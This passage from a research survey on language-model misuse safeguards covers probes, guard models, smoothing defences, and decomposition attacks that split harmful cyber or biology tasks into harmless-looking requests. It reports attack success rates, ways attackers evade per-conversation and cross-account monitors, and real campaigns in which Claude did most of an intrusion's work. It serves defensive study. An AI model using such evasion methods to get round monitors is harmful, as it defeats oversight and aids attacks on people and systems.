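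Google has also deployed probes to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Averaging over the whole input dilutes a harmful passage, so one of their designs picks out the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. Another passes only uncertain cases, about 8% of inputs, to a language model, and makes fewer errors than that model would alone. These methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

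Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used a more elaborate probe on Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe updates a memory at every token, so each score can depend on what came earlier. They divided conversations into passages and labelled each one separately to teach the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Both figures are for a false-alarm rate of up to 5% on a set of difficult harmless conversations, a much looser standard than Anthropic's.

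When Alfano and colleagues replayed earlier adaptive attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But because the attacks were recordings, the result is weak evidence about attackers who know the probe is there. A language model also labelled the probe's training data, which may give the probe an advantage in matching similar labels.

Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. Karne found that probes weaken as requests become less explicit, which is a reason not to rely on this argument, although Anthropic trained its probe on far more varied disguises.

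Text detectors have done no better against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four stand-alone prompt-injection detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that gets past a filter may still make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when the questions were asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

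It is hard to measure this loss on dangerous questions, because few people can judge the answers and nobody should publish them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

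(*B* − *J*) / *B*,

where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. A tax of 91%, which one attack imposed, leaves an accuracy of about 8%.

Some other attacks had almost no tax, and the tax was unrelated to how often an attack succeeded. An attack with a high success rate can therefore still produce mostly useless answers. To check that the artificial refusals hadn't distorted the results, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training made it refuse them. They used similar problems about unicorns and potions as a control for the strange wording. In this test, the tax was as high as 26%.

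Larger Llama models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests, more capable Claude models lost less. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology and general science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and transcripts showed that stronger models could decode some that Haiku could not.

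The studies probably disagree partly because they used different attacks. When an attack uses another model to rewrite a question, the rewrite may change the question's meaning, and then even a very capable model will get it wrong. Zhu and colleagues instead used fixed templates and ciphers, tried ten ways of prompting for each and kept the best result, so their figures are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

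The tax remains on some tasks. It was higher on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent's multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost an average of 40%. Some elaborate ciphers evaded Anthropic's classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy when using them. The filter still helps against such disguises, because attackers have to accept worse answers to evade it. The automated attack avoids this trade-off, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

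### Undoing the disguise first

Canonicalisation requires the defender to identify and reverse the disguise. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes text before computing its embedding, because the embeddings of encoded requests otherwise lie close to those of harmless ones. Its preprocessor checks for three known patterns. The OpenClaw study recommends decoding repeatedly, since one encoding may contain another.

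Repairing disguised text before classification works well for small, predictable changes. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, repaired look-alike letters, inserted spaces and repeated characters. Six such attacks changed an average of 8.7% of the classifier's individual verdicts, and the repair step reduced this to 3.0%. It completely neutralised the look-alike letters, which a simple table can map back to the originals. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker could look for a change that the repair rules don't cover.

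Translation is less exact. In *Obscure but Effective* (2026), translating the model's outputs before filtering them reduced one attack's success rate on DeepSeek-Reasoner from 36% to 26%. The filter can recognise the harmful meaning only if the translator preserves it, and translation tends to fail on unusual forms of language.

Using a language model as the decoder would cover more disguises but take more compute. A decoder that uses little compute will always leave gaps if the protected model can read disguises that the decoder can't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the model provably cannot catch everything.

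### Guard models for many languages

A provider can also skip the translation and use a guard trained in many languages. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), PolyGuard's developers used machine translation to cover 17 languages, while Llama Guard 4 was trained on both translated and expert-written examples.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares how well such guards recognise harmful answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *R* is the share of harmful answers caught and *P* is the share of flags that are correct.

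| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 68.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

Qwen3Guard has nearly closed the gap between these languages with fewer parameters than the others. Results for harmful requests are similar. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scores 89.8 in English and 85.7 to 87.2 in eight other languages. Newer guards aren't always better. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in all four languages here, losing about 16 points in both Arabic and Japanese.

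Many of the test questions are translations. *Exstill* (2026), which also ranks Qwen3Guard-4B first among six guards, notes that PolyGuardPrompts is an English test set translated into 17 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tests its guard on PolyGuardPrompts because the set shares no English source material with the guard's training data. That is a fair test of new content, but the test set and the training data both began as English text, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the guard handles requests that speakers of other languages would write themselves.

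RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted, is a better check. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), PolyGuard scores as high as 91.3 on RTP-LX in individual major languages but averages 78.6 across 30 others.

A guard can score equally well in two languages and still give different verdicts on the same request. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and 80 of the same 100 in Arabic. If it misses a different 20 in each language, an attacker who can choose the language gets 40 past it. A provider would have to compare the verdicts on each request in both languages to find this weakness, because the average scores are the same.

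### Rewriting, back-translation and voting

Another group of defences changes the input without trying to identify the disguise. The simplest method is to paraphrase each request before the model reads it, which assumes that the attack depends on exact wording and the harmless part of the request does not. That assumption is reasonable for attacks that append a string of nonsense. But if a fluent request is harmful because of its meaning, any faithful paraphrase should be harmful too.

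The term back-translation covers two defences. One translates a text into another language and back to remove suspicious wording. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested this and ordinary paraphrasing against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a code-writing model produce malicious code. Paraphrasing reduced the attacks' average success rate from roughly 89% to 24% on one benchmark. Some attacks survived because the rewriting model, GPT-5, can keep the trigger words.

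The other kind of back-translation starts from the model's answer. A model infers what request could have produced that answer, and the system refuses if the protected model would refuse the inferred request. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, with the protected model also inferring the request. The method can remove an elaborate disguise from the request, but it works only if the answer reveals what the user wanted. Coded answers do not, so they defeat this method just as they defeat an output classifier that never receives the request.

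Voting defences, also called smoothing, make several altered copies of a request, have the model respond to each and follow the majority. SmoothLLM changes random characters, while semantic smoothing uses paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do with the altered copies. If the model refuses each of seven copies independently with a probability of 70%, the majority refuses 87% of the time, but if that probability is 30%, the majority refuses only 13% of the time.

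Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove a general version of this condition. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the chance of refusing a single copy is at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2*N*)).

For ten copies and a success rate of 95%, this comes to about 0.89. The theorem guarantees a refusal only if the alterations already make the model refuse nearly every time, and it gives no way to tell whether they will do so for a new attack.

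*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested that point on six open models with 100 publicly available jailbreaks written in fluent language. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. A third defence, erase-and-check, relies on the attack being a removable suffix. It deletes progressively more of the end of a prompt and runs a filter on each shortened version. The attack success rate with erase-and-check was 13.2%, however much of the prompt it deleted.

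These averages support the argument that rewriting does little against meaning-based attacks, but the evidence that it can make models less safe is weaker. Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence, so they had no room to improve. Phi-4 had the largest increase, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, but Pratap and colleagues did not adjust for making 30 comparisons. Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with a filter that can block prompts but not alter them, so differences of that size are probably noise.

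The results of adaptive tests are less bleak. Lin and colleagues used PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises its request after seeing the response. Their own method, DR-Smoothing, first damages each copy of the request and then rewrites it into normal text. The table shows results for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the last column shows the model's accuracy at following ordinary instructions. The results for the two rewriting methods are from the versions that learned which rewrite to apply.

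| Defence | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | – | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 34% | 40% | 44.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 8% | 10% | 47.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 24% | 22% | 58.7% |
| DR-Smoothing | 12% | 16% | 61.2% |

Erase-and-check blocks the most attacks, but both it and SmoothLLM make the model much worse at harmless tasks. The adaptive attack barely improved on the fixed one, and did slightly worse against semantic smoothing, which suggests that PAIR is a weak test of these defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* similarly reports that adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones. That experiment used an attack that appends an optimised suffix, which is the kind SmoothLLM was designed to disrupt.

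*EvoDefense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 14.2% of the time against newer models defended by semantic smoothing, depending on the attack and the model (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash). These models refuse many attacks even without smoothing, so smoothing accounts for only part of the low success rates.

An adaptive test can also target the wrong part of a defence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that first compares each request with a store of known jailbreaks and then has a language model examine it. The attacker replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, to make each request look less like the stored ones. Of 1,440 prompts, 16.1% got past the comparison, 3.3% also got past the language model and 1.4% produced a harmful answer. The original prompts had succeeded more often, at 4.9%. The synonyms may have weakened the attacks, and the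 attacker stopped revising as soon as a request passed the comparison. Revising each request until it also got past the language model would test the whole system much better.

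## Can harmful work be assembled from harmless answers?

Translation, encoding and indirect wording succeed when a safeguard misjudges a request. Decomposition splits a harmful task into requests that are each harmless, so it can succeed even when the safeguard judges every request correctly.

### Why each request passes

Suppose a harmful task needs three parts, A, B and C, each of which also has ordinary uses. Of every 10,000 people who ask for A, 9,999 want it for work or study and one wants it for the harmful task. A filter that refuses A stops one attacker and turns away 9,999 other people, so it should usually allow the request. The same goes for B and C. The attacker then combines the three answers on a private computer, where the provider can't see what they are for.

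The evidence of harm is that the same user asks for every part. If one user in a hundred asks for each of three parts, for unrelated reasons, only one in a million will ask for all three by chance. A stateful monitor can use this evidence if it can link the three requests.

Jailbreaks that have the model itself recombine the pieces are disguises, because the model still writes a harmful answer that an exchange classifier may recognise. In a pure decomposition, no filter receives a harmful answer.

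### Leakage through permitted answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called this attack a mosaic prompt. They represent a filter as a function that leaves permissible text unchanged and replaces any other text with something permissible. Even if the filter never makes a mistake, a user can collect several permissible texts and assemble an impermissible one from them. The user has to know how the parts fit together, although a model might supply that knowledge too. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures like access controls and user monitoring.

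A later paper by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measures how much permitted answers give away. An attacking model first tries to answer a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology or chemistry. It then puts several related questions to a larger model and tries the original question again. If *p*₀ is the probability it gives to the correct option beforehand and *p*₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

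*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

The researchers used only questions that a guard model flagged as unsafe, and had the same guard check every request and answer. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the mean leakage on biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR, the jailbreak that repeatedly revises its request. The guard flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. This comparison favours decomposition, because PAIR had to get an answer to the question that the guard was known to flag. Being able to choose the right option in a test is also very different from being able to use the knowledge.

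Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how many answers a model would have to withhold to limit the leakage. Their defence returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty answer otherwise. To keep the expected leakage per answer below ε, it sets *t* to ε/*L*, where *L* is the most that any single answer could leak. If *L* is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the model answers 20% of the time. In the simplest case, leakage adds up over questions, so keeping the total below 0.1 for someone who asks ten questions means answering only 2% of the time. Ordinary users would get empty answers just as often. A provider could apply the rule only to risky subjects, but it would still need to know *L*, which depends on every possible question and on what each attacker already knows.

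### Pairing a weak model with a strong one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a weaker model that refuses less.

In one experiment, researchers asked models for programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of 300 cases and Claude 3 Opus in none, but together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama did both parts of the divided task itself, it succeeded in only 3%, so dividing the work was not enough without the stronger model. The gain was much smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Opus. Claude wrote the test cases and GPT-4 judged the results,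 so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise of 40 points.

### What a fair test requires

A successful attack shows that decomposition helped only if three conditions hold. The strong model must refuse the whole task, or the attacker could simply ask for it. The attacker's own model must fail at the task alone, or the strong model may have added nothing. The strong model's safeguards must also allow each part the attacker sends, or the attack is partly an ordinary jailbreak. It also helps to know whether the strong model could do the whole task if it were willing, because a failed attack may only mean that the task was too hard.

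Most tests use a weak model as the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls such a model a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. A person may plan better than the model or give up much sooner.

### DecompBench

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, introduce DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that work with databases, code repositories, messages and stored files. They built the tasks to meet four criteria:

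- The whole task is harmful in itself.
- It takes a sequence of steps that depend on one another.
- Each step is harmless in isolation, but completing them all achieves the harmful goal.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model that never refuses.

GPT-4o split each task into about six parts on average. The agents received each part in a new conversation, but their earlier changes to files and databases remained. The table gives results for the seven agents and for a small Llama model with its refusals removed.

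| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | up to 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 0% | – | 0% | – |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its parts. With six parts per task and independent refusals, the six agents' task refusal rates correspond to refusing only about 1% to 3% of the parts.

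Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase in completed tasks. Qwen completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it didn't refuse. If it had refused nothing and done equally well on the tasks it had previously refused, its completion rate would have risen from 15.7% to about 21%, but it rose to 32%. The remaining gain probably came from receiving a plan and smaller jobs.

The benchmark only approximately meets its third criterion. Three guard models judged about 97% of the parts harmless when shown each one alone. If the other 3% were spread independently, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged part. GPT-4o was also instructed to hide harmful details, so the results reflect some disguise as well as decomposition.

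The fourth criterion depends on which weak model the attacker has. The Llama model completed none of the tasks, but it dates from 2024. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 15.7% of them whole, so an attacker using it would not need to split those tasks.

### A weak model that asks for help

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use a weaker model to direct the attack. This small open model, with its refusals removed, works on the task and can send questions to a stronger model when it gets stuck. Each question opens a new session, so the stronger model has no access to the earlier ones.

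The researchers used two collections of automatically marked security exercises. CyBench consists of competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. For each pair of models, they kept only the tasks that the strong model could solve but refused when given an added safety prompt, and that the weak model failed to solve without help in up to three attempts. The weak model had the same supporting software with and without help. The table shows how many of these tasks each weak model then solved with help, again in up to three attempts.

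| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Success depended heavily on the weaker model. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma-4-31B solved 57% of its CyBench tasks and Gemma-4-12B solved 10%. Gemma-4-12B did worse even though at least seven of its 21 tasks were easy enough for Gemma-4-31B to solve without help. Weak evidence from BountyBench suggests that a model's skill at working alone is an imperfect guide to how much it gains from help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 tasks alone, but only Gemma-4-31B gained from consulting GPT-5.5. This difference could be due to chance, since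 three successes placed at random among the two models' 18 tasks would all go to Gemma-4-31B about one time in ten.

Some of the recoveries may also be luck. A weak model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will fail three times in a row about half the time. After those failures, it still has a 49% chance of solving the task in the next three attempts without help. A second unassisted run on the same tasks would measure this effect. Muse's failure on all its BountyBench tasks suggests that extra attempts alone don't achieve much there.

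A more important limitation is that the strong models solved all these tasks when asked directly. They refused only after the researchers added a stricter safety prompt, so a real attacker could have skipped the consultation. Russinovich and colleagues applied the same prompt to every consultation, so their results are good evidence that decomposition can get around a given policy, but weaker evidence about the providers' own safeguards.

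The study's biology test comes closer to testing those safeguards. An expert wrote marking schemes for eight kinds of harmful request, and Grok-4.3 marked the answers out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly, because it blocked or refused the requests. Gemma-4-31B scored 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. Consulting GPT-5.5 added 7.8 points despite the safeguards. The software added more, 13 points, but it included information from the marking schemes. A higher mark for a written answer doesn't show that anyone could carry it out.

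### Evidence from real attackers

Attackers split tasks in practice. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Some had spread risky work across several sessions and files. Others claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or described the work as a security competition. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

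The clearest case in the Talos report is Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software divided attacks on roughly 30 organisations into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and had Claude carry them out. Besides splitting the work, the operators had to pose as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

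Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The espionage group used 30 attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its software linked the techniques into a largely automatic operation.

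These reports establish that attackers use decomposition, but they can't show how often it works. Ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 10,000. Talos could read only the logs of people careless enough to leave them behind. Guru and colleagues selected accounts for which they had enough detail, and Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Providers are also least likely to notice the attackers who split their tasks best. Attackers often combine splitting with false claims about who they are, so a report of a successful attack rarely shows how much the splitting contributed.

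### What limits the method

The attacker has to know which parts the task needs and which to ask for. In one BountyBench task, Gemma-4-31B examined the files itself, asked three questions and succeeded with help from either strong model. Muse-Glimmer-30B failed three times with each. In its attempts with Opus 4.8, it asked 18, 21 and 27 questions, and kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse could open.

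The parts must also work together. If each of six answers is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six are correct only 53% of the time, so the attacker has to find and repair errors. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its results. On DecompBench, most failures on split tasks came from the agent's mistakes rather than refusals. Talos similarly found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI.

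Better open models should make it easier for attackers to plan the work and combine the answers. Jones and colleagues found that combinations of models generally succeeded more often when either model was stronger. But an attacker with a better model also needs less help, so decomposition matters most while the attacker's model can direct the work but still lacks some of the knowledge.

Splitting a task into harmless questions doesn't help with some tasks, because they have an essential part that the safeguard is designed to withhold. An attacker whose own model can't supply that part gains little from collecting the others. In the biology test, consulting the strong models helped most with knowledge that has many legitimate uses. It made almost no difference to one kind of request, which needed critical information that those models consistently withheld.

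## Can a provider recognise a task that has been split up?

A stateful monitor can recognise a split-up task only if it analyses the requests that make up the task together. An attacker can make this hard by spreading those requests over many conversations and accounts.

### Within one conversation

The simplest stateful monitors follow a single conversation. *THRD* (2026) describes one in which a language model reads the messages in order and decides whether the conversation as a whole shows malicious intent. Another component checks each answer only after the user has received it, and the result counts towards the decision on the next message. An attacker can therefore get one partly useful answer before the monitor reacts. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reports that TurnGate checks each proposed answer against the conversation history before releasing it, and blocks at the earliest turn that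 would enable harm.

Averaging the risk scores of separate messages is a poor way to judge a conversation, because harmless messages can hide a risky one. Nine messages scored 0.1 and one scored 0.9 average only 0.18. A monitor can avoid this problem by reading each new request together with a running summary of what the user has obtained so far. But an attacker can defeat any of these monitors by opening a new conversation for each part of the task.

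### A history for each account

A provider can also follow an account across conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for such monitors in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They had GPT-4.1 turn existing questions about hazardous biology into more dangerous ones, and kept only those that Claude refused and weak models got wrong. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. A weak model then split these into harmless-looking parts. It also split the original questions, which models almost never refuse, and a monitor had to tell the two kinds of parts apart.

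Judging one part at a time barely worked. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76. A provider could instead read an account's most recent requests together, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out of that window by asking many harmless questions. Brown and colleagues therefore gave a judge model the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Diluting the history with harmless questions still raised the false positive rate considerably. The test is hard in one way, because both sets of parts concern hazardous subjects, but the defender had the advantage of training on examples of the same attack.

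A list of suspicious requests can omit a part that looks innocent. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead keeps a ledger of capabilities. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack needs. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which of those capabilities they supplied. Suppose an attack needs four. If one session supplies the first, another supplies none and a third supplies the second and fourth, the ledger reads 1101, or three out of four. The monitor flags the account when this share reaches a threshold. Harmless sessions and repeated requests don't change the ledger.

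Magnet was tested on 336 cases, about half of them attacks, and caught 75.0% of the attacks. A monitor that selected the 20 most relevant messages from the whole history caught 72.0%, and one that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. At least 94% of each monitor's flags were correct. This is good evidence for looking across sessions, but Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the monitor that selected messages.

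The ledger should have a clearer advantage when an attacker floods the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the selected messages and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Copies can't remove anything from Magnet's ledger, so its drop in recall probably comes from inconsistent readings by the language model. Differences of several points in this test therefore mean little.

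A ledger that never deletes entries also becomes less informative over time. If 20% of long-standing users eventually ask for each of three parts, for unrelated reasons, 0.8% of them will have asked for all three, or 800,000 people in a service with 100 million such users. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one account.

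### Looking across accounts

An attacker who uses a new account for each part starts with an empty ledger every time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore group similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. Their monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
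2. The program computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier traffic.
3. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious members.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to enough, a language model reads the suspicious members together and decides whether to refuse the request.

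Comparing a new request with clusters of earlier requests is much faster than comparing it with each one, and about 99% of requests take barely longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers tested the design by having a weaker model direct GPT-5.2 agents through security exercises, giving each agent one innocent-looking part. They hid these conversations among records of ordinary coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one request, so the attacker might have received several answers before the refusal.

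| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Clustering helps at both ratios, but real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to 1, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would include about 400 harmless ones that were wrongly refused. By comparison, Anthropic's latest cascade of classifiers refuses 0.05% of its traffic.

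Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, with access to its scores and clusters. They found they could split an attack between neighbouring clusters by renaming files or changing the vocabulary, so the researchers had the monitor consult several related clusters at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack under new accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still hide the parts of a task with enough effort to disguise them.

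Clustering requests by subject works less well when the parts of a task concern different subjects. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to place requests with the same harmful aim close together. Training moves the parts of a harmful task closer to one another and to the task itself. It moves harmless requests away from them, but not closer to each other. TwinGate compares each new request with all earlier ones, without using account information, and blocks it if the nearest one is close enough. To limit false alarms, it also uses an ordinary embedding to check whether a request means nearly the same as an earlier one, and if so, copies the earlier verdict.

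TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks that were not in its training data, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a billion harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean two million wrongly blocked. Adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

TwinGate's developers also argue that each further part is exponentially harder to hide. If every earlier part rules out a share γ of the wordings still usable, finding a wording for part *i* takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(*i* − 1) tries. If γ is one half, the sixth part takes about 32 tries. A program can produce that many wordings quickly, so this offers little protection when a task has only a few parts.

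### Identical requests, different outcomes

Similar requests may come from one attacker or from several people with similar needs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ambiguity limits every monitor of this kind.

Suppose three new accounts ask for parts A, B and C of a task, one part each. They could belong to an attacker who will combine the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who each need one answer. The wording, order and account details are the same in both cases, so the monitor has to treat them alike. Releasing all three answers lets the attack succeed if the accounts belong to an attacker, but blocking one unfairly denies a stranger an answer if they don't.

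Analysing the requests more closely doesn't help, because everything a provider could compute from them, including draft answers, embeddings and the model's internal states, is also the same in both worlds. The proof holds even if the monitor recognises perfectly which capability each request would supply.

Sun and colleagues then calculate how well a monitor can do for a given number of wrongful blocks. They assume that the attacker tries each part once, following a fixed plan, and that ordinary users ask for the same parts. As far as the provider can tell, any of the matching requests is equally likely to be the attacker's. Under these conditions, the lowest achievable attack success rate on the least protected task is

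ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the expected number of innocent matching requests that the monitor blocks during the attack. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task with certainty. For each task, that is the number of requests ordinary users make for the part they request least often, and *D* is the total across all the tasks.

For example, suppose there is one task with three parts, for which the provider receives 40, 10 and 25 innocent requests. Blocking every request for the second part stops the attack but also blocks 10 innocent requests, so *D* is 10. If the provider accepts only one wrongful block on average, it can block all requests for the second part 10% of the time and otherwise allow everything. The attack then succeeds 90% of the time. No other rule does better, because the provider cannot distinguish the attacker's request from innocent requests for the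 same part, so it must block them equally often.

### Recognisable users and repeated attempts

A provider can do much better if it recognises its ordinary users. Suppose that the 10 innocent requests for the second part all come from one established customer, while the attacker uses a new account. The monitor can block each account's first request for that part. This stops the attacker and blocks only one of the customer's requests.

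The same rule performs very differently on Sun and colleagues' data depending on how they group the ordinary users. To stop every one-attempt attack, the rule must block 0.8% of the innocent requests if those for each part come from one stable group, but 17.5% if every ordinary user is new. Across 800 random groupings between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when the rule blocked 1% of the innocent matching requests.

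Retries remove much of this advantage. An attack that needs four parts, each released half the time, succeeds in about 6% of cases (0.5⁴) with one attempt per part. With five independent attempts per part, each part gets through 96.9% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and all four get through in 88% of cases.

A monitor could keep blocking each retry, but ordinary users retry too, so wrongful blocks would increase. Even with the most favourable grouping and a 1% limit on blocked requests, the best achievable attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The general limit, however, does not depend on the number of retries if the provider counts only the ordinary users who never get an answer and ignores their extra failed attempts.

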